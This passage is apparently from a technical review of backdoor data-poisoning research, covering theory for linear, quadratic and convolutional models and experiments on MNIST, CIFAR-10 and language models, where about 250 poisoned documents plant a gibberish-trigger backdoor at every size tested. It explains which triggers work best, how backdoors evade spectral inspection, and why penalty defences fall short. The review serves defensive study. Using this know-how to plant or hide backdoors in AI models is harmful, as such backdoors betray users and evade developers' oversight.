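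Hayase and Oh's optimised poison, which uses faint training triggers, is consistent with the right-hand side of this curve. Their kernel model had to fit every false label exactly. When there is a penalty, or when the clean data varies along the trigger direction, a model can leave the labels on very faint triggers unfitted, so the alignment is low on the left-hand side.

When the poison share $\phi$ is small, $A$ and $C$ are roughly proportional to it, while $B$ does not depend on it. An attacker with a quarter of the poison should therefore make the training trigger twice as strong, but still gets only half the alignment, so the test trigger must also be twice as strong to compensate. Seddik and Seddik's budget curve for linear classifiers follows the same square-root law.

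When the training trigger is very strong, adding poisoned data can even reduce the alignment. The false labels lower $a$, and a smaller $b$ is then enough to bring the poisoned scores to 1.

### The logistic loss

Classifiers more often use the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-t})$ for a score $t$. The pull of an example is then $1/(1+e^{t})$, which shrinks exponentially as the score grows but never reaches zero, so the poisoned score $M = \alpha b - a$ has no fixed target and can keep growing.

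It grows slowly, though. The pull on $b$ is at most about $\alpha e^{-cM}$ for some constant $c$, so $b$ can be no larger than a multiple of that. Multiplying by $\alpha$ gives, up to constants,

$$M \lesssim \alpha^2 e^{-cM},$$

which holds only if $M$ grows no faster than $\log\alpha$. Since $b = (M + a)/\alpha$ and $a$ is bounded, the alignment falls at least as fast as $\log\alpha/\alpha$. Between $\alpha = 10$ and $\alpha = 100$ this bound falls by a factor of five, while far beyond its peak the squared-loss alignment falls by a factor of about ten.

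Because $b$ is zero without a trigger, positive for moderate triggers and close to zero for very strong ones, it must have a maximum at some finite trigger strength. The proof does not rule out several peaks, but Flynn and colleagues' numerical solutions have only one.

They also trained logistic regression on the real airplane and automobile photographs, and on Gaussian points with the same means and covariance. Clean accuracy and ASR closely matched the theory on both, so the Gaussian assumption introduces little error for linear classifiers on these two classes.

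### Why low-variance directions work best

The variance $s^2$ in the first equation limits how much weight the model puts on the trigger direction. The more clean images vary along the trigger, the more noise this weight adds to clean predictions. For a given trigger length and any fixed training strength, the best direction under squared loss is therefore the eigenvector of the covariance with the smallest eigenvalue.

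One of Flynn and colleagues' simulations has 300 input dimensions, 5,000 examples and a 20% poisoning rate. With its settings, the formula's peak is at a training strength of 2.0 when the variance along the trigger is 0.2, and at 3.5 when the variance is 1.8. The height of the peak falls from 0.32 to 0.18, so a high-variance direction is worse for the attacker even at the best training strength.

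Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so fine, noise-like patterns have low variance and broad changes in brightness have high variance. The low variance that makes a noise-like trigger effective can also make it hard to see.

### Why clean accuracy rises

At a training strength of zero, the poisoned images are airplanes with the wrong label, and they push the weights away from the true class difference. As the trigger gets stronger, the model can fit the false labels through $b$, and those labels interfere less with $a$. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' face experiments, where clean accuracy fell furthest when the trigger was an almost invisible cartoon.

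A larger $a$ does not automatically mean better accuracy, because multiplying all the weights by two changes no decision. Clean accuracy is $\Phi(a/\sigma)$, and the variance of the scores has three parts:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{s_\mu^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\,a^2 + s^2 b^2 + \zeta.$$

The first part comes from the variance $s_\mu^2$ of the inputs along the class difference, and the second from their variance along the trigger. The third, $\zeta$, comes from random errors in the weights due to finite training data, and vanishes with unlimited data. If the trigger part is also negligible, $\sigma$ is proportional to $a$, and clean accuracy stays constant as $a$ grows. With finite data, increasing $a$ reduces the relative effect of the noise.

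For CIFAR-10, Flynn and colleagues calculate that $\zeta$ makes up 19.7% of the variance and the class difference 79.9%, while the trigger contributes less than 0.5%. The noise is this large because 3,072 pixel values are a lot for 9,600 images. (They give the poison share for this calculation as 5% in one place and 10% in another.)

The effect on accuracy is still modest. If $\zeta$ stays fixed at a fifth of the variance, a 10% increase in $a$ raises $a/\sigma$ by about 2%. This would raise the accuracy of an 84% accurate classifier by about 0.4 percentage points.

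The evidence for the three findings differs by model:

| Finding | Linear, squared loss | Linear, logistic loss | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR peaks at a finite training strength | Proved that trigger alignment has one peak | Proved that trigger alignment has a maximum; measured on photographs | Measured |
| Clean accuracy rises with training strength | Proved that $a$ rises | Proved only that $a$ approaches its unpoisoned value for very strong triggers, with unlimited data; measured on photographs | Measured |
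| Low-variance directions work best | Proved | Measured on photographs | Measured |

All the proofs assume Gaussian clusters and a trigger that is nearly unrelated to the class difference. They do not cover networks that learn their own features, so the cause of the peak in ResNet-18 is still unknown. The poisoned examples may lose their influence there too, as in the linear model. But a deep network could also learn a detector whose threshold lies somewhere between no patch and a very bright one, so a fainter patch at test time would not activate it. Under either mechanism, ASR would fall when the training trigger is much stronger than the test trigger, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

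### Bounds that do not depend on the classifier

Wang and colleagues take a different approach and do not choose a classifier at all. Let $R$ be the model's error on the poisoned data as a whole, where error means the average gap between the predicted probability and the true one. Let $h$ be the probability that a clean input lies at least $\alpha/4$ from its class centre along the trigger direction. For a trigger at right angles to the class difference, their upper bounds then take the form

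$$\text{clean error} \le \frac{R + Kh}{1-\phi}, \qquad \text{error on triggered inputs} \le \frac{R + Kh}{\phi},$$

with $K$ a constant. The denominators appear because a model can have a low average error and still do badly on a small part of the data. With 1% poison, the bound on triggered inputs is 99 times as large as the bound on clean ones.

The poison share sets the denominators. The other two factors, the trigger and the distribution of clean data, determine $h$, which measures how far clean inputs spread into the region where the poisoned ones lie. A strong trigger in a direction where clean data is rare makes $h$ small. For Gaussian data, that direction is again the eigenvector with the smallest variance. Flynn and colleagues derive the same direction from the resistance of the clean data, and Wang and colleagues derive it from the overlap between clean and poisoned inputs.

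The bounds also imply a minimum trigger strength. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the poisoned model's error shrinks as fast as a clean model's as the training set grows. They assume the clean error falls like a power of the number of examples $n$. The Gaussian overlap falls like $e^{-\alpha^2/\text{const}}$, so it shrinks as fast as the clean error only if $\alpha^2$ grows in proportion to $\log n$. The trigger therefore needs to be only about 1.3 times as strong for ten million training examples as for ten thousand. These results hold for a fixed poison share, and Wang and colleagues leave open what happens as the share goes to zero.

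If clean data does not vary at all along some direction, such as the dark corner pixel in MNIST, there is no overlap, and a trigger of any strength above zero succeeds. Wang and colleagues use this result to explain why imperceptible triggers work. They argue that images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values and leave many directions unused.

That result depends on Wang and colleagues' assumption that the model learns the poisoned distribution at the same rate as the clean one, so it can separate poisoned from clean inputs however close together they are. A penalised linear classifier cannot do this. In Flynn and colleagues' equation, the penalty limits the response to a triggered input even when $s^2 = 0$, and the response shrinks with $\alpha^2$. An imperceptible trigger therefore needs both an unused direction and a model flexible enough to exploit it.

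Wang and colleagues' simulation is weaker evidence for their claim about direction than it could have been. They drew 100 points from two Gaussian clusters in the plane, poisoned 20% of them, and varied the angle and length of the trigger. The attack worked best when the trigger was at right angles to the line between the class centres. But the data also had low variance in that direction, so the simulation cannot show which of the two properties mattered.

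To test trigger strength on real networks, they attacked ResNets on MNIST and CIFAR-10, poisoning 5% of the training data. The trigger was a small square in the corner of the image, with every pixel set to the same value, between 1 and 30 on a scale that goes up to 255.

| Pixel value | MNIST: ASR | MNIST: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: ASR | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 82% | 51% | 82% |
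| 3 | 91% | 89% | 62% | 81% |
| 10 | 97% | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| 15 | 97% | 99% | 87% | 90% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 93% |

The corner is dark in MNIST images, so the pixel value is the trigger strength. At a brightness of 1 the ASR is 72%, so a trigger far too faint to see can work in an unused direction, although clean accuracy suffers greatly. Clean accuracy rises with trigger strength here with ten classes, as it did in Flynn and colleagues' experiment with two.

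The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. The ASR rises from 51% to 99% when the value that replaces the corner of each photograph increases from 1 to 30, but the length of the trigger vector cannot be the reason. Both values make the corner almost black, and in any photograph whose corner was brighter than 30, the larger value changes the image less.

Wang and colleagues also compared four existing attacks on CIFAR-10. Three newer attacks changed low-variance pixels more than the *BadNets* patch did, relative to those pixels' usual variation. This agrees with the theory, but the attacks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than Flynn and colleagues' comparison of 20 patterns of equal length.

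The argument about unused directions also applies to generative models. Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to draw the digit specified by a label. They added an eleventh label paired with sevens that had a square in the corner. The model drew these sevens when given the new label and still drew ordinary digits otherwise, with a mean squared error below 0.01 in both cases. The new label is the trigger, and it lies entirely in an unused direction because it never appears in clean training data.

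### An earlier model with no classes

The linear theory began with a simpler case. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, analysed ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, on inputs of pure Gaussian noise with arbitrary labels. The trigger is the only thing in the data for the model to learn. They used the same strength in training and at test. With a vanishing penalty and fewer dimensions than examples, they give the average output on a triggered input as

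$$\frac{2\alpha^2\phi}{1+\alpha^2\phi}.$$

The output rises towards a limit without peaking, as expected when both strengths change together. The alignment with the trigger, which is this expression divided by $\alpha$, peaks at $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{\phi}$.

The factor of 2 appears to be a mistake. The formula's value approaches 2 for strong triggers, but a least-squares fit should approach $+1$, the label of the poisoned examples. Flynn and colleagues' later formula gives half the value when the two class centres are set equal. The curve has the same shape with or without the factor.

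Granziol and Flynn predict that ASR rises linearly with the poison share at first and then levels off. With the halved formula, a trigger of strength 2 and the proportions of MNIST (784 pixels and 60,000 images), the predicted ASR is 51% at a share of 0.1%, 63% at 1% and 88% at 5%. Without poison it is 50%, because the model has no real classes that would make one label more likely than the other.

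Image classifiers often show an S-shaped curve instead, which adding classes to the model explains. A triggered image then starts well inside its true class, with a score of $-a$, and the first poisoned examples move it towards the boundary but not across it. ASR is the normal distribution function of that score, and this function is S-shaped.

Granziol and Flynn's own measurements on CIFAR-10, with a residual network of 110 layers, show the slow start in one of two settings. The step size of gradient descent made a large difference:

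| Poison share | ASR, step size 0.01 | ASR, step size 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 77.2% |
| 0.3% | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| 1% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| 3% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| 10% | 97.9% | 98.6% |

The linear theory describes the exact minimum of the loss, which is the same for every step size, so it cannot predict the 75-percentage-point gap in the first row.

The effect of regularisation is also more complicated than Cinà and colleagues' experiments suggest. A larger penalty reduces both the weights' alignment with the trigger and the noise in the weights, and ASR depends on the ratio of the two. Granziol and Flynn calculate that a larger penalty tends to help the attacker for proportions like those of MNIST and about 1% poison. They also found that a smaller penalty lowered ASR on CIFAR-10 at low poison shares. The dark corner pixel is an exception, because only the penalty limits its weight.

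### Attack strength and visibility

An attacker may also want the finished model to pass inspection. One form of inspection uses the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its top eigenvector is the pattern to which the loss is most sensitive. In linear regression this matrix is $ww^\top$, so any tilt of the weights towards the trigger appears in it. Granziol and Flynn poisoned a linear digit classifier with a small cross and could see the cross clearly in the top eigenvector.

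On CIFAR-10, the trigger disappeared from the top eigenvector at poison shares where the attack still worked. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, offers an explanation based on kernel regression. Suppose $m$ poisoned examples lie at almost the same point $x_p$, and a triggered test input $x_0$ lies at a distance $r$ from it. The poison then changes the output at $x_0$ by

$$\Delta = k(x_0, x_p)\, \frac{m}{n\lambda + k(x_p,x_p)\,m},$$

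where $k$ is the kernel's measure of similarity and the target label is $+1$. The change is proportional to $m$ at first and then levels off. For a Gaussian kernel with length scale $\ell$, the main curvature that the poison adds at $x_0$ is

$$\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,\Delta^2.$$

The added curvature grows with the square of the poison's effect, so poison with a tenth of the effect adds only a hundredth of the curvature. The factor $r^2$ matters even more. With $\ell = 1$, reducing $r$ from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the similarity from 0.88 to 0.999, which makes the attack slightly stronger, while the curvature for the same $\Delta$ falls by a factor of 100. This cannot happen with a linear kernel, because its slope is the same everywhere.

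The distance $r$ measures how far the triggered test image is from the poisoned training images, not how strong the trigger is. Using different trigger strengths in training and at test increases $r$. Two different photographs with the same trigger are far apart in pixel space, so Granziol applies the argument to the network's internal features. In a CIFAR-10 network with 1% poison, adding the trigger to automobile images reduced the distance between their average features and those of the target class from 5.9 to 1.6. Across all nine non-target classes, the distance fell to between 20% and 30% of its original value.

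Granziol's claim that such attacks are provably undetectable by spectral methods is too strong, because the theorem concerns only the curvature at the triggered image. Between the clean image and the triggered one, the output changes from one class to the other, so the slope must be steep somewhere, and steeper for a fainter trigger. A defender who examined the right intermediate image could find this steep slope. For a deep network, the curvature also depends on how strongly the pixels affect the features, and a backdoor may make that effect large in the trigger direction.

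Experiments with residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show the lag, with ASR already high at poison shares where the top eigenvector had little overlap with the trigger. However, the top eigenvector can still reveal a trigger that people can barely see. An attack that slightly warps the whole image left a grid pattern in it even at a poison share of 0.1%.

As a defence, Granziol penalises the squared slope of the loss with respect to the pixels. In the kernel model, this penalty makes the network less sensitive to small differences between inputs but necessarily makes the training data harder to fit. The table gives results at 2% poison with data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images).

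| Penalty strength | 90 epochs: clean accuracy | 90 epochs: ASR | 450 epochs: clean accuracy | 450 epochs: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

After 90 epochs, the strongest penalty almost eliminated the backdoor, and Granziol claims to have produced the first networks "immune to data poisoning". But longer training with the same penalty brought the ASR back to 70.7%. Longer training improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and ASR only slightly. At an ASR of about 82%, it gave 1.4 percentage points more clean accuracy, but at a clean accuracy of about 79%, the ASR was about 71% for both training lengths.

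## Feature learning and the cost of a backdoor

A linear classifier can respond to a trigger only by changing the direction of its weight vector. A neural network can also build a detector, a unit that barely responds to ordinary inputs but responds strongly to the trigger. Seddik and Seddik ask how much weaker the trigger can be when the model has such a detector. They use the smallest model that can contain one, a single neuron with a linear and a quadratic part, and solve its training problem exactly.

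### A neuron with a quadratic part

The neuron's output is

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}\,(u^\top x)^2 + c.$$

The vector $u$ is the feature direction, the curvature $\beta$ sets how strongly the neuron responds to large values of $u^\top x$ of either sign, and $c$ is a constant. The predicted label is the sign of $f$. With $\beta = 0$, $f$ gives a linear classifier, which Seddik and Seddik use as their model of lazy training. In their feature-learning regime, they set $u$ to the trigger direction, and training fits $w$, $\beta$ and $c$. In both regimes, training minimises the squared error on the Gaussian mixture with unlimited data.

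We measure distances in units of the noise. Each class centre then lies at a distance $S = \sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu}$ from the midpoint, and the best possible clean accuracy is $\Phi(S)$. A trigger of strength $\alpha$ has length $A = \alpha T$, where $T = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$. The scaling laws assume that the trigger is perpendicular to the class difference in these units.

Without poison, training sets $\beta$ to zero. The two clean clusters are mirror images, so the squared term has the same distribution in both and is useless for telling them apart. Poison changes this. In the poisoned cluster $u^\top x$ is about $A$, and every example has the label $-1$, so a negative $\beta$ reduces the error. To first order in the poison share $\pi$, the weight along the trigger and the curvature are

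$$w_v \approx -k\,\pi A, \qquad \beta \approx -k\,\pi A^2, \qquad k = \frac{1+2S^2}{2(1+S^2)}.$$

The trigger displaces a test input by the same $A$. The linear part therefore changes the input's score by $w_v A \approx -k\pi A^2$, and the quadratic part changes it by $\tfrac{\beta}{2}A^2 \approx -\tfrac{k}{2}\pi A^4$. Training and testing each contribute a factor of $A$ to the linear part's change and a factor of $A^2$ to the quadratic part's. At $A = 10$, the quadratic part's first-order contribution is 50 times the linear part's.

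These contributions level off once the model fits the poisoned labels. When the share is very small and the trigger very strong, Seddik and Seddik obtain

$$\text{ASR} = \Phi\!\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\,r\right), \qquad r_{\text{linear}} = \frac{\pi A^2}{2+\pi A^2}, \qquad r_{\text{quadratic}} = \frac{\pi A^4}{4+\pi A^4}.$$

A given attack success rate (ASR) fixes $r$, which fixes $\pi A^2$ in the linear model and $\pi A^4$ in the quadratic one. The strength $A$ needed to reach that ASR is therefore proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$ in the linear model and $\pi^{-1/4}$ in the quadratic one.

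When $S = 1.5$, clean accuracy is 93.3%. With $T = 1$, reaching an ASR of 90% requires $r = 0.759$ under the formula, which means $\pi A^2 = 6.29$ or $\pi A^4 = 12.6$.

| Poison share of the source class | Strength needed, linear | Strength needed, quadratic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 | 13 |

The class centres are three units apart, so a trigger of strength 251 would be far larger than the distance between them. Pixel values have a limited range, so many images could not contain such a trigger.

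The quadratic figure for 1% is too optimistic because the limiting formula ignores noise along the trigger direction. Squaring $A + z$ gives a term $2Az$, so the detector amplifies that noise along with the trigger. In the exact solution, a strength of 6 gives an ASR of about 80%, and reaching 90% takes a strength of about 7.7. At a share of 0.01% the error is small, and the exact ASR is about 89%.

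### Why the attack success rate stays below 100%

In both regimes, ASR approaches a ceiling as the trigger gets stronger. Squared error penalises a score beyond the label as much as one that falls short, so the average score on triggered inputs settles at $-1$. The noise along the class difference still moves individual scores, because the model needs weight in that direction to separate the clean classes. The resulting spread is $S/(1+S^2)$, which gives

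$$\text{ASR}_{\max} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+S^2}{S}\right)$$

for small poison shares. With $S = 1.5$ the spread is 0.46 and the ceiling is 98.5%. A quadratic detector reaches the same ceiling with a weaker trigger.

Since $(1+S^2)/S$ is at least 2, the ceiling cannot fall below 97.7%, so it does not explain attacks that level off well below that. The ceiling may also result from the squared loss, since the logistic loss has no fixed target for the score.

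### Which trigger directions are cheap

The required trigger strength is proportional to $1/T$ in both regimes. If $v$ is an eigenvector of the covariance with variance $s^2$, then $T = 1/s$, so a direction with larger variance needs a stronger trigger. For example, a direction with variance 4 has $T = 0.5$, while one with variance 0.25 has $T = 2$ and needs a trigger only a quarter as strong. This follows from Seddik and Seddik's own formula but contradicts their conclusion that "a trigger along a direction of large within-class variance is cheaper".

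With this correction, the result for the quadratic neuron agrees with Flynn and colleagues' finding that the lowest-variance direction is best for the attacker. In their image-based simulations, Seddik and Seddik use the highest-variance direction, which they present as a stealthy attacker's choice. By their formula, this direction requires the largest budget, so using it shifts both budget curves upwards without changing their exponents.

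### How well the evidence supports the exponents

Fixing $u$ at the trigger assumes that feature learning has already succeeded. Seddik and Seddik checked this assumption by training $u$ and the other parameters together with gradient descent, using a 10% poison share and $S = 1.5$. The learned direction had 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger at $A = 4$ and 64% at $A = 16$, and ASR stayed within three percentage points of the best achievable.

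A partly learned feature can be enough. Write $h$ for the overlap as a fraction of its maximum. The linear and quadratic parts then combine approximately as

$$r = \frac{G}{4+G}, \qquad G = 2\pi A^2(1-h^2) + \pi A^4 h^4.$$

In the example above, a half-learned feature ($h = 0.5$) at a share of 0.01% needs a strength of about 37. That is twice what a fully learned feature needs, but far less than the 251 needed in the linear model.

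The quadratic part dominates when $h$ is well above $\pi^{1/4}$. This threshold is 0.56 at a share of 10%, so the overlap of 0.64 only just exceeds it. At 0.01% the threshold falls to 0.1, but the check does not cover shares that small. The check also uses the average loss over unlimited data, whereas a real network would have to find the trigger direction from a few poisoned examples among many clean ones.

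The fits to image data are simulations on Gaussian points, with 10,000 training points for each pair of classes, such as threes and eights in MNIST or ships and birds in CIFAR-10. Seddik and Seddik set the feature direction by formula and found slopes close to $-1/2$ and $-1/4$, which confirms that the algebra holds with realistic covariances and a finite sample. The shares ranged from 1% to 36%, so the figures for 0.01% are extrapolations.

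Some of the paper's reported results do not fit the theory. On MNIST, clean accuracy is 97% for what the paper calls the quadratic neuron and 85% for the linear model. The best classifier for two Gaussians with equal covariance is linear, so a quadratic term cannot add 12 percentage points. With 1% poison and a strength of 1, the ASR is 97% for the quadratic neuron and 15% for the linear model. The linear model's results at a strength of 5 imply that $T$ is about 2.4, and for that value the theory predicts an ASR of only about 20% for the quadratic neuron. The column headings are "rich" and "lazy", so the numbers may come from a separate experiment on networks.

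In that experiment, Seddik and Seddik compared a network with frozen features to one that learned its features, on synthetic data, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. At every poison share, a weaker trigger was enough to reach target ASRs of 60% and 90% in the feature-learning network. This supports the predicted direction more directly than the simulations do. But they do not describe the network's architecture or report exponents for it, so the experiment does not confirm the fourth-root law.

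It is also unclear how much of the theoretical gap comes from feature learning. Seddik and Seddik prove that a single quadratic neuron frozen in a random direction behaves almost like a linear classifier when the input has many dimensions, because a random direction barely overlaps with the trigger. But a lazy network has many frozen neurons. For images of 784 pixels, about 308,000 random quadratic neurons are enough to build any quadratic function, including the trigger detector. With unlimited data, least squares would find that detector without changing any features. Learning the feature takes fewer neurons and less data, but the exponent of $1/4$ comes from the squaring. By the same reasoning, a cubic detector would contribute $\pi A^6$ and give an exponent of $1/6$.

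### Rising and peaking success rates

In this model ASR rises steadily with trigger strength, but Flynn and colleagues found that it rises and then falls. The two results are compatible because Seddik and Seddik test with the same strength they train with, while Flynn and colleagues keep the test strength fixed.

Seddik and Seddik's formulas also contain a peak. For small shares the curvature is approximately

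$$\beta \approx -\frac{1+2S^2}{1+S^2}\cdot\frac{2\pi A^2}{4+\pi A^4},$$

where $A$ is the training strength. Its size is greatest at $A = (4/\pi)^{1/4}$ and then falls in proportion to $1/A^2$. With 1% poison and $S = 1.5$, the peak is at a strength of about 4.5, and at 20 the curvature is only about a ninth of its maximum. An attacker who trains with a very strong trigger and tests with a weaker one would therefore lose most of the detector's effect. If the test trigger is as strong as the training trigger, the factor $A^2$ at test makes up for the smaller curvature.

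The linear model's weight along the trigger peaks at $A = \sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 14 for the same share. Cutting the poison share by a factor of 16 would quadruple the training strength at which this weight peaks, but only double it for the quadratic detector. Measuring how the peak moves in a real network as the poison share changes would therefore be one way to distinguish the two mechanisms.

### Gradient descent on a small convolutional network

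When Seddik and Seddik trained the feature direction by gradient descent, it ended up largely aligned with the trigger, but this was a numerical check with unlimited data. *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) derives mathematically how training proceeds on a finite training set. Each input in its data model consists of $P$ patches, each a vector of $d$ numbers. One patch contains a main feature multiplied by the label, $+1$ or $-1$. The main feature is one of $K$ unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_K$ at right angles to one another. The other patches contain random noise, which is stronger in one of them. The attacker takes $N$ of the $n$ training inputs from the non-target class, and in each one replaces a background patch with the trigger $v$ and flips the label.

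The network has $C$ filters and applies each of them to every patch:

$$F(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \phi(w_c^\top x_p).$$

Here $\phi(z)$ equals $z^3/3$ for small $z$ and grows linearly for larger $z$. Training changes only the filters, by gradient descent on the logistic loss.

With clean data, each training step moves a filter along the main features and the noise. The noise vectors point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while each main feature recurs in about $n/K$ inputs. The $N$ poisoned inputs also move the filter along $v$. They weaken its movement along the main features, because each poisoned input still contains its original feature but now has the opposite label.

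Let $a = w_c^\top u_k$ be a filter's response to a main feature and $b = w_c^\top v$ its response to the trigger, for a filter that starts with the right sign. Early in training, and without noise, they grow approximately as

$$\frac{da}{dt} \approx \frac{1}{2K}\left(1 - \frac{2N}{n}\right)a^2, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} \approx \frac{N}{2n}\,\lVert v\rVert^2\, b^2.$$

The squares come from the cubic activation, whose slope is $z^2$. A filter that already responds a little to a pattern learns it faster, so growth is slow at first and then accelerates. If the random starting weights have size $\sigma_0$, the initial responses are about $\sigma_0$ for a main feature and $\sigma_0\lVert v\rVert$ for the trigger. Solving the two equations gives the times at which the network has learned each pattern, up to constants and logarithms:

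$$t_{\text{feature}} \sim \frac{K}{\sigma_0}, \qquad t_{\text{trigger}} \sim \frac{n}{N\,\lVert v\rVert^3\,\sigma_0}.$$

The time needed to learn a trigger is inversely proportional to the cube of its length, because a longer trigger speeds up the filter's growth and gives it a head start. With ten main features and 1% poison, a trigger the same length as a main feature takes about ten times as much time to learn as the features do. A trigger three times that length takes only about 0.4 times as much time as the features. When the clean data has more distinct features, each is rarer, so the trigger is more likely to be learned first.

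Once the network has learned both patterns, the loss gradients become small and the early equations no longer apply. A triggered input contains two opposing signals, its original feature and the trigger. If the network's response to the main feature grew too strong, it would misclassify the poisoned training inputs, and their gradients would strengthen its response to the trigger and weaken its response to the feature. Li and Liu use this argument to show that the trigger continues to outweigh the feature. The argument depends on the flipped labels, because the network can fit them only if the trigger outweighs the feature.

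According to their theorem, a network trained without poison reaches high clean accuracy and low ASR. If the training data is poisoned and $N\lVert v\rVert^2$ is much larger than $n/K$, the network first reaches high ASR and later high clean accuracy as well. Both approach 100% as the patch dimension $d$ goes to infinity.

To meet this condition, the trigger length must grow like $(N/n)^{-1/2}$ as the poison share falls, the same scaling as for a linear classifier. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so attacks with shorter triggers may also work. Learning the trigger before the main features requires only that $N\lVert v\rVert^3$ be much larger than $n/K$, which gives a scaling of $(N/n)^{-1/3}$. Neither result contradicts the fourth-root law, because neither describes the weakest trigger that works.

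The theorem's other assumptions are far from practice. The trigger must be orthogonal to every main feature, and the share of poisoned data must shrink towards zero as the problem grows. The patch dimension $d$ must be large enough that $nP^2K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt d$. With 10,000 training images, each patch would need far more than 100 million values, whereas a whole MNIST image has 784.

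### Tests on digits and photographs

Li and Liu trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, to distinguish zeros from fives in MNIST, and ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes from birds in CIFAR-10. They used two triggers, a *BadNets* patch and a pattern in all four corners of the image. On CIFAR-10 with the patch trigger and 5% poisoning, the poisoned data had a faster-falling loss and larger gradients than the clean data during the first five epochs (passes through the training data). Both results fit the prediction that the network learns a sufficiently strong trigger first.

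On MNIST, ASR depended on the size of the training set as well as the poison share. The table shows ASR for the patch trigger after 80 epochs.

| Training images | 1% poison | 2% | 4% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 69.0% |
| 4,000 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| 6,000 | 0.3% | 84.3% | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| 8,000 | 7.0% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 79.2% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

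Clean accuracy was above 99% in all of these runs, so in the runs where the attack failed, the network learned the digits without learning the trigger.

For a given trigger and number of main features, Li and Liu's condition on the number of poisoned examples requires a constant share. They say that the falling share in larger training sets supports this condition, but their formula for the learning time explains the result better. With a fixed number of epochs and a fixed batch size, the number of training steps is proportional to $n$. The time needed to learn the trigger is proportional to $n/N$, so the number of poisoned examples needed to learn it within those steps is the same for every $n$. For training sets of 4,000 to 10,000 images, the smallest tested poison shares that gave an ASR above 95% correspond to 160 to 200 poisoned images.

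More poison also sped up learning, but less than the formula predicts. With 10,000 digits, ASR settled above 95% after 18 epochs when the poison share was 2% and after 9 epochs when it was 10%. If the time were inversely proportional to the share, it would have fallen to fewer than four epochs.

The experiments also allow a rough test of the budget curves on real images. Li and Liu blended the trigger into the image at four strengths, with 6,000 training images and shares from 1% to 10% in steps of one percentage point. The next table gives the smallest share at which ASR exceeded 95%.

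| Blend strength | MNIST, patch | MNIST, corners | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none up to 10% | 9% | none up to 10% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 3% | 3% | 2% |

Blending moves each image by an amount proportional to the blend strength. Halving the strength should therefore quadruple the required share under the square-root law and multiply it by 16 under the fourth-root law. When the strength fell from 1 to 0.5, the required share less than doubled in all four columns, and even allowing for the coarse steps, it rose by a factor of at most about 2.3. When the strength fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the results for the corner trigger were closer to the square-root law, with the required share rising from 4% to 9% and from 2% to 5%.

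At high strengths, these networks gained less from a stronger trigger than either budget curve predicts, possibly because both curves are for a model fully trained on unlimited data, where a stronger trigger can always compensate for less poison. A network trained for a limited number of epochs, with about a hundred poisoned images in its data, may fail to learn even a very visible trigger.

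## Number or share: how many poisoned examples are needed

Li and Liu's digit networks needed about 160 to 200 poisoned images whether the training set held 4,000 images or 10,000. Language models also need a roughly constant number of poisoned examples, over a much wider range of dataset sizes. Developers train larger models on more text, so if a backdoor required a fixed share of the training data, attackers who plant text on the public web would have to plant more of it to reach larger models. At a share of 0.1%, a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) would require about 260 million poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues used about 420,000 to plant a backdoor in a model trained on that much text.

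### Seventy-two language models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained every combination with three random seeds. This gave 72 models, with training sets of 6 to 260 billion tokens.

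Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a short keyword (the trigger) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes gibberish after the keyword and normal text otherwise. This behaviour is easy to measure during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be observed only after later training has taught the model to refuse them.

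These runs have no attack success rate (ASR). The experimenters had each model continue 300 texts, with and without the keyword, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote. For $T$ tokens to which the model gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, perplexity is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 50 means each token is as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the keyword raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase they judged to mean noticeably degraded text.

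With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training. With 100, it failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

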